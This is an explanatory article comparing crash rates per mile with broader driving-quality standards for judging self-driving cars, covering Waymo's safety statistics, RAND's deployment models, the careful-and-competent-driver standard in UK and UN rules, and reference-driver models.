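# Accidents per mile and the quality of driving: two ways to judge self-driving cars

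## What accidents per mile and driving quality each measure

In a self-driving car, software does all the driving and no person watches the road. Companies, regulators and journalists mostly judge these cars by accidents per mile, which they compare with the figure for human drivers. Another measure is driving quality, meaning how well the cars drive in every way that matters to the people around them. This includes avoiding crashes, obeying the law, being predictable, making way for others and taking no needless risks.

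Two cars that each crash once in a million miles look equally safe by accidents per mile, even if one drives much worse. One might drive as a good instructor would wish, while the other brakes hard on a clear road for no reason, stops in a narrow street with an ambulance stuck behind it, and drives past a school bus that has stopped to let children off. If the second car hits nothing on these occasions, its crash count doesn't change. The school bus and ambulance examples are based on real problems. Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* reports that the cars of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* covers a federal demand that developers keep their cars out of the way of police, fire trucks and ambulances.

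### Who or what is driving

The engineering society SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (all driving, everywhere). The most important division is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, a person drives and the car helps, with either steering or speed at Level 1 and with both at Level 2. General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise are Level 2 products, so their drivers have to stay alert the whole time. From Level 3 up, an automated driving system (ADS) drives the car. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), defines an ADS in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) as hardware and software that can together perform the entire "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis. According to ANSI (2018), that task includes the moment-to-moment work of handling a car in traffic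 but not strategic decisions, such as where to go.

A Level 3 system needs a person in the driver's seat who will take over when alerted, while a Level 4 system doesn't, as long as it stays within set conditions. Level 5 cars do not exist yet. Nearly all the debate about crash rates concerns Level 4 systems, such as Waymo's.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) assigns a level to whichever feature is switched on at the time, so the same car can be at Level 2 one day and Level 0 the next. It does not count automatic emergency braking by itself as driving automation, because the system acts only for a moment and the driver then continues driving.

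The crash record of a Level 2 car depends on both the software and the person supervising it. If the car seldom crashes, that may be because the software is good or because an attentive human keeps catching its mistakes, and the crash count alone can't show which. According to NHTSA, companies also sometimes labelled driver assistance as an ADS, and the reverse, under earlier versions of its reporting rules.

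Even a Level 4 car drives itself only in the places, road types, weather and times of day its developer designed it for. These are its operating conditions (technically, its "operational design domain"). Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the example of one feature for freeway traffic jams and another for a particular neighbourhood in good weather. The conditions can be quite specific. Issues in Science and Technology's *Can Automated Vehicles Prove Themselves to Be Safe?* mentions cars that may need to avoid roundabouts or left turns.

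A fair comparison therefore has to use human driving under the same conditions. Otherwise the results are likely to be biased, as Fraade-Blanar, Blumenthal and colleagues (2018) warn in *Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety*, a report that the research organisation RAND produced after Uber's self-driving division asked for help. Waymo's driverless cars stayed off freeways from 2021 to 2024, so Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) removed freeway miles and crashes from the human data when they compared the two for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in *Rise of the machines*. They could not match every condition; for instance, the human mileage data did not separate day from night.

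For the ADS, the comparison counts only driverless miles, those with no human in the driver's seat. Waymo calls these "rider-only" miles, but Teoh and colleagues prefer "driverless operation" because many of the cars had no rider either. The restriction excludes test drives with a human supervisor, who might take the wheel and prevent a crash that the software would have had. A car still counts as driverless if a person in an office advises it remotely.

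### Outcomes, behaviour and quality

"Accidents per mile" is a loose phrase, and nobody can compute it until they have decided how bad an accident has to be. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues separate a measure, which is an idea such as "crashes with severe injury", from a metric, which is a recipe such as "crashes with an injury of 3 or more on the Abbreviated Injury Scale per 100,000 miles". The usual recipe for a crash rate takes the number of vehicles involved in crashes of a stated severity and divides it by the miles that vehicles of that kind drove:

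crash rate = (vehicles involved in crashes of the stated severity ÷ miles driven) × 1,000,000

In the IIHS study, driverless Waymo cars drove about 50 million miles and were involved in 64 crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same four cities, as Smart Cities Dive reported.

The calculation counts vehicles rather than collisions, so when two human drivers run into each other, the human total rises by two. It also doesn't account for fault, so a car hit from behind while waiting at a red light adds as much to its fleet's rate as a car that crashed after running the light.

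A crash rate is an outcome measure, meaning it counts harm that has already happened. Injuries, deaths and repair bills are outcome measures too, and safety engineers often call all of them "lagging". A behaviour measure records how the car drives, such as its following distance, hard braking or traffic violations, whether or not harm follows. Engineers call these measures "leading" when they use them to predict outcomes. RAND's *The New AV Challenge* (2018) lists four things worth tracking, and only one of them, crashes and injuries, is an outcome. The others are traffic violations, takeovers by human test drivers, and "roadmanship", roughly whether a car gets through traffic safely and without near misses.

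Measures of driving behaviour are older than self-driving cars. *DriveFuzz* (2022), a paper about finding faults in driving software, notes that Allstate, Progressive and State Farm have programmes that set premiums partly by how often a customer brakes, accelerates or turns hard. The paper applies the same idea to simulated driving, adding skids and the closest distance to other road users. It calls the result a "driving quality metric" and uses it to steer the simulation towards situations where the software is likely to fail.

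*DriveFuzz* uses the term much more narrowly than people in this dispute do, treating rough driving as a sign that a crash may be coming. But a car that holds up an ambulance has driven badly whether or not it is more likely to crash. Behaviour is therefore worth measuring for two different reasons: it may forecast crashes, or it may matter in its own right. An argument against the first reason, such as a finding that hard braking predicts very little, would not affect the second.

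### Why the crash rate is the narrower target

Accidents per mile is one outcome measure that relates to one part of driving quality. It leaves out the rest in three ways.

Accidents per mile counts only crashes. If the patient in the blocked ambulance dies, the measure leaves out that serious harm because no vehicle hit anything. It also leaves out near misses. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA considered proposals to widen crash reporting but kept its requirements unchanged, noting that making companies report near misses would add to their burden.

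A crash rate also tells us nothing until crashes have happened, and by the time there are enough to learn from, the company may have replaced the software involved. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues make this point about mileage in general, noting that past performance may not reflect how safe a system is after an upgrade.

Then there is the averaging, which I suspect readers underrate.

A crash rate spreads every failure over all the miles a fleet drives, including millions of easy ones. For example, a hypothetical fleet meets a stopped school bus once every 5,000 miles and passes it illegally each time, and one in 10,000 of these passes ends with the car striking a child. That adds one crash per 50 million miles, which would raise a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles to 1.30. The change would be easy to miss, even though parents would find the car's behaviour intolerable.

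For reasons like these, TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs*, a British report on how a regulator should monitor self-driving cars on the road, concludes that a single measure based on traffic safety statistics is not enough and that regulators need both outcome and behaviour measures. NHTSA seems to be taking a similar approach. The rulemaking agenda that the Office of Management and Budget publishes includes a plan for repeatable tests of how an automated driving system behaves, along with metrics to predict and track safety outcomes.

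Accidents per mile is a narrow measure, but nearly everyone agrees that a crash is bad. People agree less about whether a slow merge or a cautious stop is bad. Crashes are also easier to count than driving behaviour is to define. Traffic Technology Today notes that even a near miss has no widely accepted definition. A count of hard braking doesn't distinguish a driver who brakes for no reason from one who brakes because somebody cut in.

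Issues in Science and Technology points out that a car could comply with every federal safety standard and still drive straight into a wall, because those standards do not cover driving. A crash count would identify that car without anyone first having to define good driving. Crash counts also offer some protection against panic. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, wants people to judge the technology by consistent data over millions of miles rather than by "a single viral video".

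### Where the crash counts come from

Crashes are countable, but different people count them for different purposes. In the United States there are three main sources.

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order (SGO) has required companies to report crashes that happen while an automated driving system (ADS) is engaged or within 30 seconds afterwards. Under the current version, in force since June 2025, companies have five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those involving a death, a trip to hospital or an airbag deployment, and can report lesser damage monthly. NHTSA describes the order as an early warning of defects, not a basis for "apples-to-apples" comparison, and does not collect mileage under it. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily. Other companies publish few or none, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

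Most of the human benchmark, the crash rate that researchers compare an ADS against, comes from police records. These records cover the whole country, but around half of crashes, and a third of crashes with injuries, never reach the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). By contrast, companies under the SGO used to report very small incidents, including one in which a car scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

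Insurance claims are another source of crash data, since a driver who never called the police may still file a claim. Researchers have used these claims as a benchmark for human drivers, though Teoh and colleagues caution that alternatives to police data can be hard to obtain or limited to one place and period.

### The dispute

There are three competing views on how to use these measures. The first is to count crashes and call an ADS the better driver if it hurts fewer people per mile than human drivers do, treating everything else as minor. The second is to work out what a competent, attentive human would have done in the same situation (engineers call such a model a reference driver) and check whether the car did at least as well. The third is to judge the driving as a whole, including crashes, lawfulness, predictability and consideration for others. Supporters of these views disagree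 about how firmly anyone can know a crash rate when serious crashes are rare and the records do not match, how much bad driving is not reflected in that rate, and whether a car's everyday behaviour predicts its later crashes. They also disagree about whether people agree enough about what good driving is for anyone to score it, and about how companies will influence either kind of score once permits and sales depend on it.

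## The case for counting crashes

The simplest of the three views judges driving by the harm it causes. More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016, according to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), whereas a clumsy merge usually annoys somebody and delays them a few seconds. Most people would put up with a great many clumsy merges to prevent one death. So on this view, a car that merges badly but rarely hurts anyone is a better driver than a smoother one that hurts people more often.

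Outsiders can also check a crash count. On its public website, the Safety Impact hub, Waymo publishes files with the miles its cars have driven in each city, the federal report number of every crash it counts, and the human crash and mileage data behind the comparison. A researcher who distrusts the result can recompute it from those files. Waymo writes the crash reports itself, but the Standing General Order requires it to file them, and NHTSA can investigate if the reporting looks inconsistent. A claim that a car drives considerately would be hard to audit in this way.

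Counting leaves little to taste, too, since nobody needs a theory of good driving to see whether an airbag went off.

### What waiting would cost

If harm is what matters, then once automated cars crash less than people do, keeping them off the road leads to more deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves tried to estimate how many.

Kalra and Groves modeled US road deaths over several decades. The result depends on how quickly people give up their old cars, how quickly automated cars improve, how much automation changes the amount people drive, and whether ordinary cars get safer too. Nobody knows these things, so they ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions instead of making one forecast.

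RAND describes two of the scenarios in detail. In one, buyers can get an automated car in 2020 that is 10 percent safer than the average human driver. These cars take 40 years to reach 80 percent of all miles driven, but by 2035 they are about 90 percent safer than today's human drivers. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other scenario, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which don't go on sale until 2040. These cars reach 80 percent of miles in 30 years rather than 40, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070, about 520,000 fewer than in the first scenario.

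A report described in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* compared introducing self-driving cars when they are 10, 75 or 90 percent better than human drivers. Introducing them at 10 percent saved more lives in the long run in every scenario, and in the short run in most of them. The 10 percent threshold could prevent thousands more deaths than the stricter ones over 15 years, and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

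RAND's results depend heavily on the assumption that the cars learn by driving. A large fleet meets more unusual situations than a small test fleet, so in RAND's early scenario the cars are already 90 percent safer five years before those in the late scenario go on sale. If developers could learn as much from simulation and supervised testing, a strict rule would delay the cars less, and fewer people would die because of the delay. Cars that never got beyond 10 percent better would save far fewer than 1.1 million people.

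Kalra thought the right threshold was probably "somewhere in between" slightly better than average and nearly perfect. She didn't conclude that regulators should allow the cars as soon as they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver, and she worried that a crash by even a fairly safe automated car could cause a backlash that halts the industry. RAND paid for the research from donations and its own income. It disclosed that Kalra's spouse had co-founded Nuro, a self-driving company, after working on Google's driverless car project, and said that neither he nor the companies had influenced the report.

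The 2020 scenario didn't come true, since nobody could buy such a car that year. Driverless cars arrived instead as company-owned taxis in a few cities, and the safety advantage Waymo now reports is much larger than 10 percent. The argument still applies to companies with newer and less proven systems. But it leaves open how anyone would know that a car had passed any given threshold, a problem Kalra herself raised. Regulators need a crash rate they can trust to determine that.

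### Building a crash rate

A raw count of crashes isn't enough to judge safety, because a growing fleet like Waymo's could have more crashes every month even while its cars became safer. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) therefore ranks comparisons of crashes per mile above incident reports alone.

In January 2024, experts from universities, insurers and self-driving companies met in Washington to discuss how to make such comparisons. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) sets out fifteen recommendations that came from this work (RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation). Four of its fifteen authors work for Waymo and two for IIHS. Where bias is likely to remain, the checklist recommends that researchers test how much their choices affect the results, or choose the method that understates the automated car's safety, which is inconvenient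 for a company with good results. Waymo says it designed its own comparison to comply with the checklist.

Researchers first have to decide which crashes to count. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's velocity changed by as much as 1 mph. Police records contain few human crashes like that, so comparing them with all of Waymo's reports would make its cars look much worse than they are.

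Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, and those in which its car was in a valid parking space, because police data don't count such vehicles either. This keeps the two counts consistent, but it also excludes crashes in which a Waymo stopped or swerved and other vehicles then hit each other without touching it.

The next choice is how severe a crash must be to count. Waymo concentrates on crashes that injured anyone, crashes that set off an airbag, and crashes with a "serious injury or worse", meaning that the police recorded an incapacitating injury or a death. Including deaths matters because a system that turned serious injuries into deaths would lower a count of serious injuries alone and look safer. Some outcomes that seem objective can also mislead. Scanlon and colleagues note that an automated car may need a tow after a light knock that damages its sensors,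 while a human could have driven the same car home.

The rate also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, as an example from Waymo shows. Two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, which makes one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 per 100 miles. A driverless car also travels 100 miles and then hits a car from outside its fleet, so its company records 1 crash per 100 miles. The driverless car then looks twice as dangerous as the two human drivers, although each of them also crashed once in 100 miles.

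This is an easy mistake because agencies often publish the number of crashes rather than the number of vehicles in them. In 2022 the United States had about 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That gives 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

Waymo takes the human miles from state estimates of passenger vehicle traffic in the areas where it operates, excluding freeways. It then adjusts the benchmark in two ways.

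One correction is for underreporting. NHTSA estimates that 32% of crashes with injuries go unreported. If only 68 in every 100 are recorded, the true number is about 1.47 times the recorded number. Waymo applies this correction to the any-injury benchmark but not to the airbag or serious-injury benchmarks, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

The other adjustment is for location. A taxi fleet goes where its customers are, and human drivers tend to crash more often in dense parts of a city. Suppose that humans crash 6 times per million miles downtown and twice in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is 3. If a taxi fleet does three-quarters of its driving downtown, the right benchmark for it is 5:

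(0.75 × 6) + (0.25 × 2) = 5

Waymo does the same calculation with many small map cells. It can't adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

### How chance affects the rate

Even a perfectly matched rate depends partly on luck, since a fleet with the same underlying risk will have more crashes in some years than in others. Statisticians usually describe such counts with the Poisson distribution. If a fleet would have λ crashes on average over a given distance, the probability of exactly k crashes is:

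P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

An "exact" 95% interval gives the range of averages that fit the observed count, k, reasonably well. If the true average were at the lower limit, a count of k or more would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the same is true of a count of k or fewer at the upper limit.

*Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, reports an injury rate of 0.41 per million miles over Waymo's first 7.14 million driverless miles, which works out at 3 crashes. The exact 95% interval for 3 crashes is about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, or 0.09 to 1.23 per million miles. The current rate of 0.67 is well inside that range, so the increase doesn't show that Waymo's safety has deteriorated.

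The number of human miles in the comparison affects the uncertainty much less than the number of self-driving miles. Waymo started with its 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, a 71% reduction compared with human drivers, and varied the number of human miles. Beyond 100 million human miles, the confidence interval hardly changed, because nearly all the uncertainty came from Waymo's smaller fleet.

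Scanlon and colleagues advise against expressing the same results as miles per crash, which can make unequal improvements look equal. Suppose one automated car goes 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another goes 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both beat their benchmarks by 250,000 miles. In crashes per million miles, though, the first car has 1 against 1.33, a 25% reduction, and the second has 2 against 4, a 50% reduction. Crashes per mile also rise in step with the number of people hurt. Unlike miles per crash, these rates can simply be added together, so 5 minor and 10 serious crashes per million miles make 15 in all.

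### Waymo's figures to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, the latest date the hub covers, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The number of injury crashes to expect from human drivers over that distance is the benchmark rate multiplied by the miles:

3.77 × 271.3 = about 1,023

Waymo's rate was 0.67, which gives about 182 crashes, or 841 fewer. The exact interval around 182 is roughly 157 to 210, so luck can't explain a gap that large. The table gives the other outcomes, with approximate counts calculated from Waymo's published rates and reductions.

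| Outcome | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected human crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 182 | 1,023 | 82% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Airbag in the Waymo vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | 13 | 288 | 95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% |

The underreporting correction raises the human injury benchmark a good deal. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

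The serious-injury result rests on only about three Waymo crashes. Even the top of the exact interval, 8.8 crashes, would be 85% below the expected 58. But Waymo needs a police report to confirm that an injury was serious and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get one in time, so a few late reports could change the figure noticeably. Waymo doesn't yet publish a separate comparison for deaths, because its cars haven't driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

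Some kinds of crash have fallen much more than others. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles where human drivers would have had 404, a difference that accounts for nearly half of the total reduction. Pedestrian injury crashes fell from an expected 93 to 7, and cyclist injury crashes from 65 to 9. Front-to-rear injury crashes fell only from 169 to 88, so they make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, against an expected 13, a difference too small to rule out chance.

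*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) offers a check that doesn't require mileage data, comparing the mix of crash types for all the companies that report under the Standing General Order with the mix for human drivers. If intersection crashes fall by more than crashes in general, they should make up a smaller share of the remaining crashes. The paper's results agree with Waymo's on intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but this method can't show whether the companies' cars crash less overall.

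A robotaxi often travels empty, so there are fewer people in it to hurt, which probably lowers Waymo's injury figures somewhat. But its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by 82% too.

Another objection is that cheap robotaxis could increase traffic so much that total crashes rise despite a lower rate per mile. Waymo replies that overall driving would have to rise by more than 80% for this to happen, which it considers unrealistic. Waymo understates its case, because with injury crash rates of 0.67 for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before injury crashes increased.

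The rate includes miles driven on old software, but Waymo's rapid growth has made this less of a problem. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts Waymo's total at 170.7 million miles in four cities by the end of 2025. By June 2026 the total for the same cities had reached 262.7 million, so about a third of those miles came from the latest six months. Waymo says the figures don't establish whether its cars are "safe enough", which it judges by other means before releasing new software.

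### The published studies

Waymo's hub uses methods from peer-reviewed papers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) is the most important and covers 56.7 million driverless miles. It sorts crashes into eleven types and compares each with a benchmark from police records and state mileage data. Intersection crashes between vehicles showed the largest reduction, and none of the eleven types was significantly more common for Waymo than for human drivers. The paper was the first of its kind to reach statistical conclusions about more serious crashes. It is Waymo's own research, so peer review and the public data are the main safeguards against a favourable choice of method. The independent IIHS study used a different method and found a 68% lower rate of police-reportable crashes, as TechSpot reported.

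Insurance claims are another test, and they take some account of responsibility, because a third-party liability claim is a demand that Waymo's side pay for someone else's loss. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, by Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, compared claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with human claims from the reinsurer Swiss Re. The human baseline drew on more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles, and the researchers adjusted it to the zip codes where Waymo drove.

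Human Progress reports that Waymo had nine property damage claims where human drivers would have had 78, an 88% reduction, and two bodily injury claims where they would have had 26, a 92% reduction. Both injury claims were still open at the time. With only two claims, the injury result is imprecise, but the upper limit of the exact confidence interval is about seven, still far below 26.

The study also compared Waymo's cars with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, because Waymo's cars are newer than most and newer cars tend to have better safety equipment. Against this group, the reductions were 86% for property damage and 90% for bodily injury, according to Waymo (2024). So the age of other people's cars explains little of the difference.

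Swiss Re carried out the study with Waymo, and at least three of the six authors work for Waymo, including Tilia Gode, its head of risk and insurance. She told NBC Bay Area that claims are "not a perfect metric", because insurers pay them for many reasons besides responsibility, but are a very good one.

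## The case for comparing with a careful driver

A self-driving fleet can crash less often than human drivers and still occasionally do something no careful person would do, such as run a red light. Supporters of a careful-driver standard usually want a low crash rate too, but they don't think it excuses such mistakes.

They also consider the average human driver a low standard. The British Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) points out that the average includes drivers who are drunk or distracted, and drivers who can drive well but are not always careful.

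Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, set out this view in detail in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024). They agree that a self-driving car must on balance be no more dangerous than a human driver, a condition known as positive risk balance. But they think this is not enough, because a good average can hide several kinds of failure.

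### What a good average can conceal

Total harm can fall while some people face more danger than before. Koopman and Widen borrow an example from the researcher Noah Goodall, in which self-driving cars kill 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. This saves 900 lives overall, but the public may still find it unacceptable. Risk could also shift onto road workers, children, people with limited mobility or people with darker skin. Companies that put immature cars on the road to improve them can also endanger present road users for the benefit of future ones. RAND avoids this problem in its early-deployment scenario only by assuming that the cars are already safer than human drivers when they go on sale.

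Waymo's record shows no such shift between broad groups, since injury crashes with pedestrians and cyclists have fallen by more than injury crashes overall. But its published comparison doesn't divide pedestrians by age or disability, so it can't rule out a shift onto a smaller group.

Designers could also move risk on purpose, for instance by having a car swerve into one bystander to spare several passengers. Koopman and Widen suggest that once the car is likely to hurt somebody, it may still try to reduce the harm, but not by hurting anyone who wasn't already in danger. They concede that this is probably not the best rule for someone who only wants to save the most lives.

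Negligence means taking less care than an ordinarily prudent person would. Koopman and Widen imagine self-driving software that runs a red light and kills a pedestrian in a crosswalk while the car's owner sleeps, as the manufacturer invited him to do. US law would treat a human driver who did this as negligent almost automatically, because breaking a traffic law without an excuse is a breach of the duty of care. Koopman and Widen want the manufacturer held to the same standard for its software's driving. A court doesn't acquit someone of killing one person because he has saved a thousand others, and forty years of perfect driving are no defence to a drunken crash. So in their view, a manufacturer whose fleet has halved road deaths should still be responsible for a death that a careful driver would not have caused.

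A self-driving car may have driven badly even if the other driver was mostly to blame for a crash. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that turned left at night across the path of a speeding car. The software had predicted that the other car would slow down and turn off, as the lane markings required. When the other car didn't, the robotaxi made an emergency stop in its path and the two collided. The other driver had broken the rules, but a careful driver would probably have waited for the speeding car to pass before turning.

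For this reason they want self-driving cars to beat human drivers both on the crashes they cause and on all crashes. If only the crashes they cause counted, a fleet that often brakes for no visible reason could have twice as many rear-end crashes as human drivers and still pass, because the driver behind would get the blame every time. Waymo's cars, by contrast, have only about half as many front-to-rear injury crashes as human drivers would.

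Comparison with the average vehicle can also make automation look safer than it is, because the car itself may be safer. A new vehicle with automatic emergency braking may crash less than a typical older one even if its automation makes crashes more likely. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis by Goodall in which early users of a supervised automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than off, though still far fewer than the average US vehicle. For Waymo, the insurance comparison with newer cars is fairly good evidence against a large subsidy.

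A car with a good overall crash rate can still have an unreasonably dangerous feature. Regulators in the United States and the European Union mostly require an "absence of unreasonable risk". US regulators judge this by weighing a product's usefulness against the number of people it endangers, the severity and likelihood of the harm, and whether the maker could feasibly have removed the danger. NHTSA usually applies the test to one feature at a time, through recalls, as when Tesla recalled cars that rolled through stop signs.

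Koopman argues in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that this test misses some dangers too. If every car in a city drove like an average 18-year-old, the roads could become much more dangerous even though no car had a specific defect that a regulator could order fixed. He therefore wants regulators to use both tests.

Koopman and Widen also worry about fairness. A company might test prototypes in a poor neighbourhood, where injured residents would probably receive less compensation. It might also let the nearest human take the blame for its technology's failures. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, federal investigators faulted both the inattentive test driver and Uber's safety culture. Prosecutors charged the driver, who received probation, but did not charge the company. A driverless taxi has no test driver to blame, although remote staff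 could be blamed in a similar way.

### Ten thousand deaths in one group

Koopman combines several of these concerns in a thought experiment. In it, every car in the United States starts driving itself tomorrow, and yearly road deaths fall from about 40,000 to 10,000. But every victim is a child in a marked crosswalk in a school zone, hit by a speeding car that had just run a red light. He stresses that he doesn't expect this to happen.

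The change would cut deaths per mile by 75%. But pedestrian deaths would rise by a third from the 2022 total that Koopman cites, 7,522 people of all ages, and every victim would be a child. He predicts that a headline about lawbreaking robotaxis killing 10,000 schoolchildren would draw far more attention than one about 30,000 lives saved, and he thinks this reaction would be justified.

The example combines three things that people might object to: the victims are vulnerable, the cars break the law, and all the deaths have one cause that engineers could presumably fix. Objecting to the fixable cause doesn't require a careful-driver standard, because someone who cared only about the number of deaths would also insist that the cars stop at red lights, which would save another 10,000 children a year. The two sides would disagree only if the repair took time. Going back to human drivers for a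 year during the repair would lead to 30,000 more deaths, so someone who counts only deaths would keep the cars running.

Koopman gives another example in which the cars needn't break any law. Affluent robotaxi passengers have no risk of dying in a crash, but the risk to pedestrians triples. Pedestrian deaths rise to about 22,600 a year, while total deaths fall by more than 17,000 from today's 40,000. This world is better by a pure count of deaths, but plenty of people would reject it because of who bears the risk.

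Much of Koopman's argument concerns what the public will accept, and the public could be wrong. But he also proposes how to make the decision. He would set a minimum for each aspect of safety, so that good results on one couldn't make up for failure on another. The minimums would include defensive driving as good as a competent commercial driver's, no substantial increase in risk for any group, and no behaviour for which a human driver could lose their licence. He sees no reason to demand perfection from a company that meets them all.

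### "Careful and competent" in law

British law already judges human drivers against the standard of a careful and competent driver, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies the same standard to software. It requires the government to write a Statement of Safety Principles that covers both the driving and its overall results. The statement must aim for authorised cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for British roads to be safer with the cars than without them.

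The Department for Transport published a draft statement in June 2026. It sets the minimum at the level of careful and competent drivers and lists ten principles that ministers must consider when deciding whether to authorise a car:

1. Obey traffic laws and the Highway Code.
2. Keep the vehicle under control.
3. Anticipate, detect and respond to hazards.
4. Adapt to the road and weather.
5. Behave predictably.
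6. Improve road safety for everyone.
7. Interact safely with all road users, especially those most at risk.
8. Interact safely with the emergency services.
9. Drive autonomously only within the limits of the design.
10. Take account of the territory where the car will operate.

The sixth principle includes avoiding a disproportionate increase in risk to any group, which is close to what Koopman and Widen want. Under the tenth, any human drivers used for comparison should be unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding.

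The draft sets no numerical target, such as a percentage reduction in collisions. The Department for Transport doubts that small British trials will produce enough data for a statistical test. It also notes that some police forces have had problems recording collisions, and that a collision rate comes too late to help decide whether to authorise a car. It prefers to test behaviour, because it assumes that cars which drive like careful people will make the roads safer.

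To compare self-driving cars with a careful driver, officials have adapted the framework that British driving examiners use. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach, and defines a careful and competent driver as someone skilled enough to start training as a driving examiner.

The British standard isn't yet final. CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives 9 September 2026 as the closing date for comments, and Beyond the Vote (2026) reports that the full regulatory framework should follow by late 2027.

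New United Nations rules use almost the same words. The Department for Transport quotes them as requiring safety at least equal to "that of a competent and careful human driver", but only "as a general concept". Manufacturers must also show that their systems are free from unreasonable risk.

These rules come in two versions because countries belong to different vehicle treaties. The United States, China, the European Union, Britain and others approved one version, a global technical regulation, on 24 June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Countries still have to put it into their own law. The other, UN Regulation No. 185, was still a draft in late 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of it on 30 July, and it will be adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. A UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving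 cars* expects it to take effect in January 2027.

Both versions leave manufacturers a good deal of freedom. They rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on monitoring and the manufacturer's own case for the system's safety, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*. Britain has proposed guidance that would ask manufacturers to explain how they apply the phrase "competent and careful". They could use either a reference driver or a set of behaviours, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026).

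### How engineers model a careful driver

An older and narrower UN rule, *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), gives numbers for a reference driver. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which control steering and speed for long periods without further commands from the driver. The guidance attached to the rule models how a competent driver responds when another car cuts in from the next lane.

The model driver perceives a risk once the other car has moved 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared.

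Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h (37 mph) and the other car cuts in at a steady 40 km/h. The gap closes at 5.56 metres per second. It shrinks by 6.4 metres before the model driver starts braking, by 2.9 metres while the braking builds up, and by 0.7 metres more before the two speeds match:

6.4 + 2.9 + 0.7 = 10 metres

If the gap is larger than 10 metres when the model driver perceives the risk, the model driver avoids the crash, so the automated car should avoid it too. If the gap is smaller, a competent driver couldn't have prevented the crash by braking, so the automated car doesn't fail the standard if it crashes.

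The model uses the same delays in every case, but people respond faster to some dangers than to others. Waymo's reference driver, NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes always on the conflict"), accounts for this. It represents someone who is sober, alert and never looks away at the wrong moment, a standard no human meets all the time.

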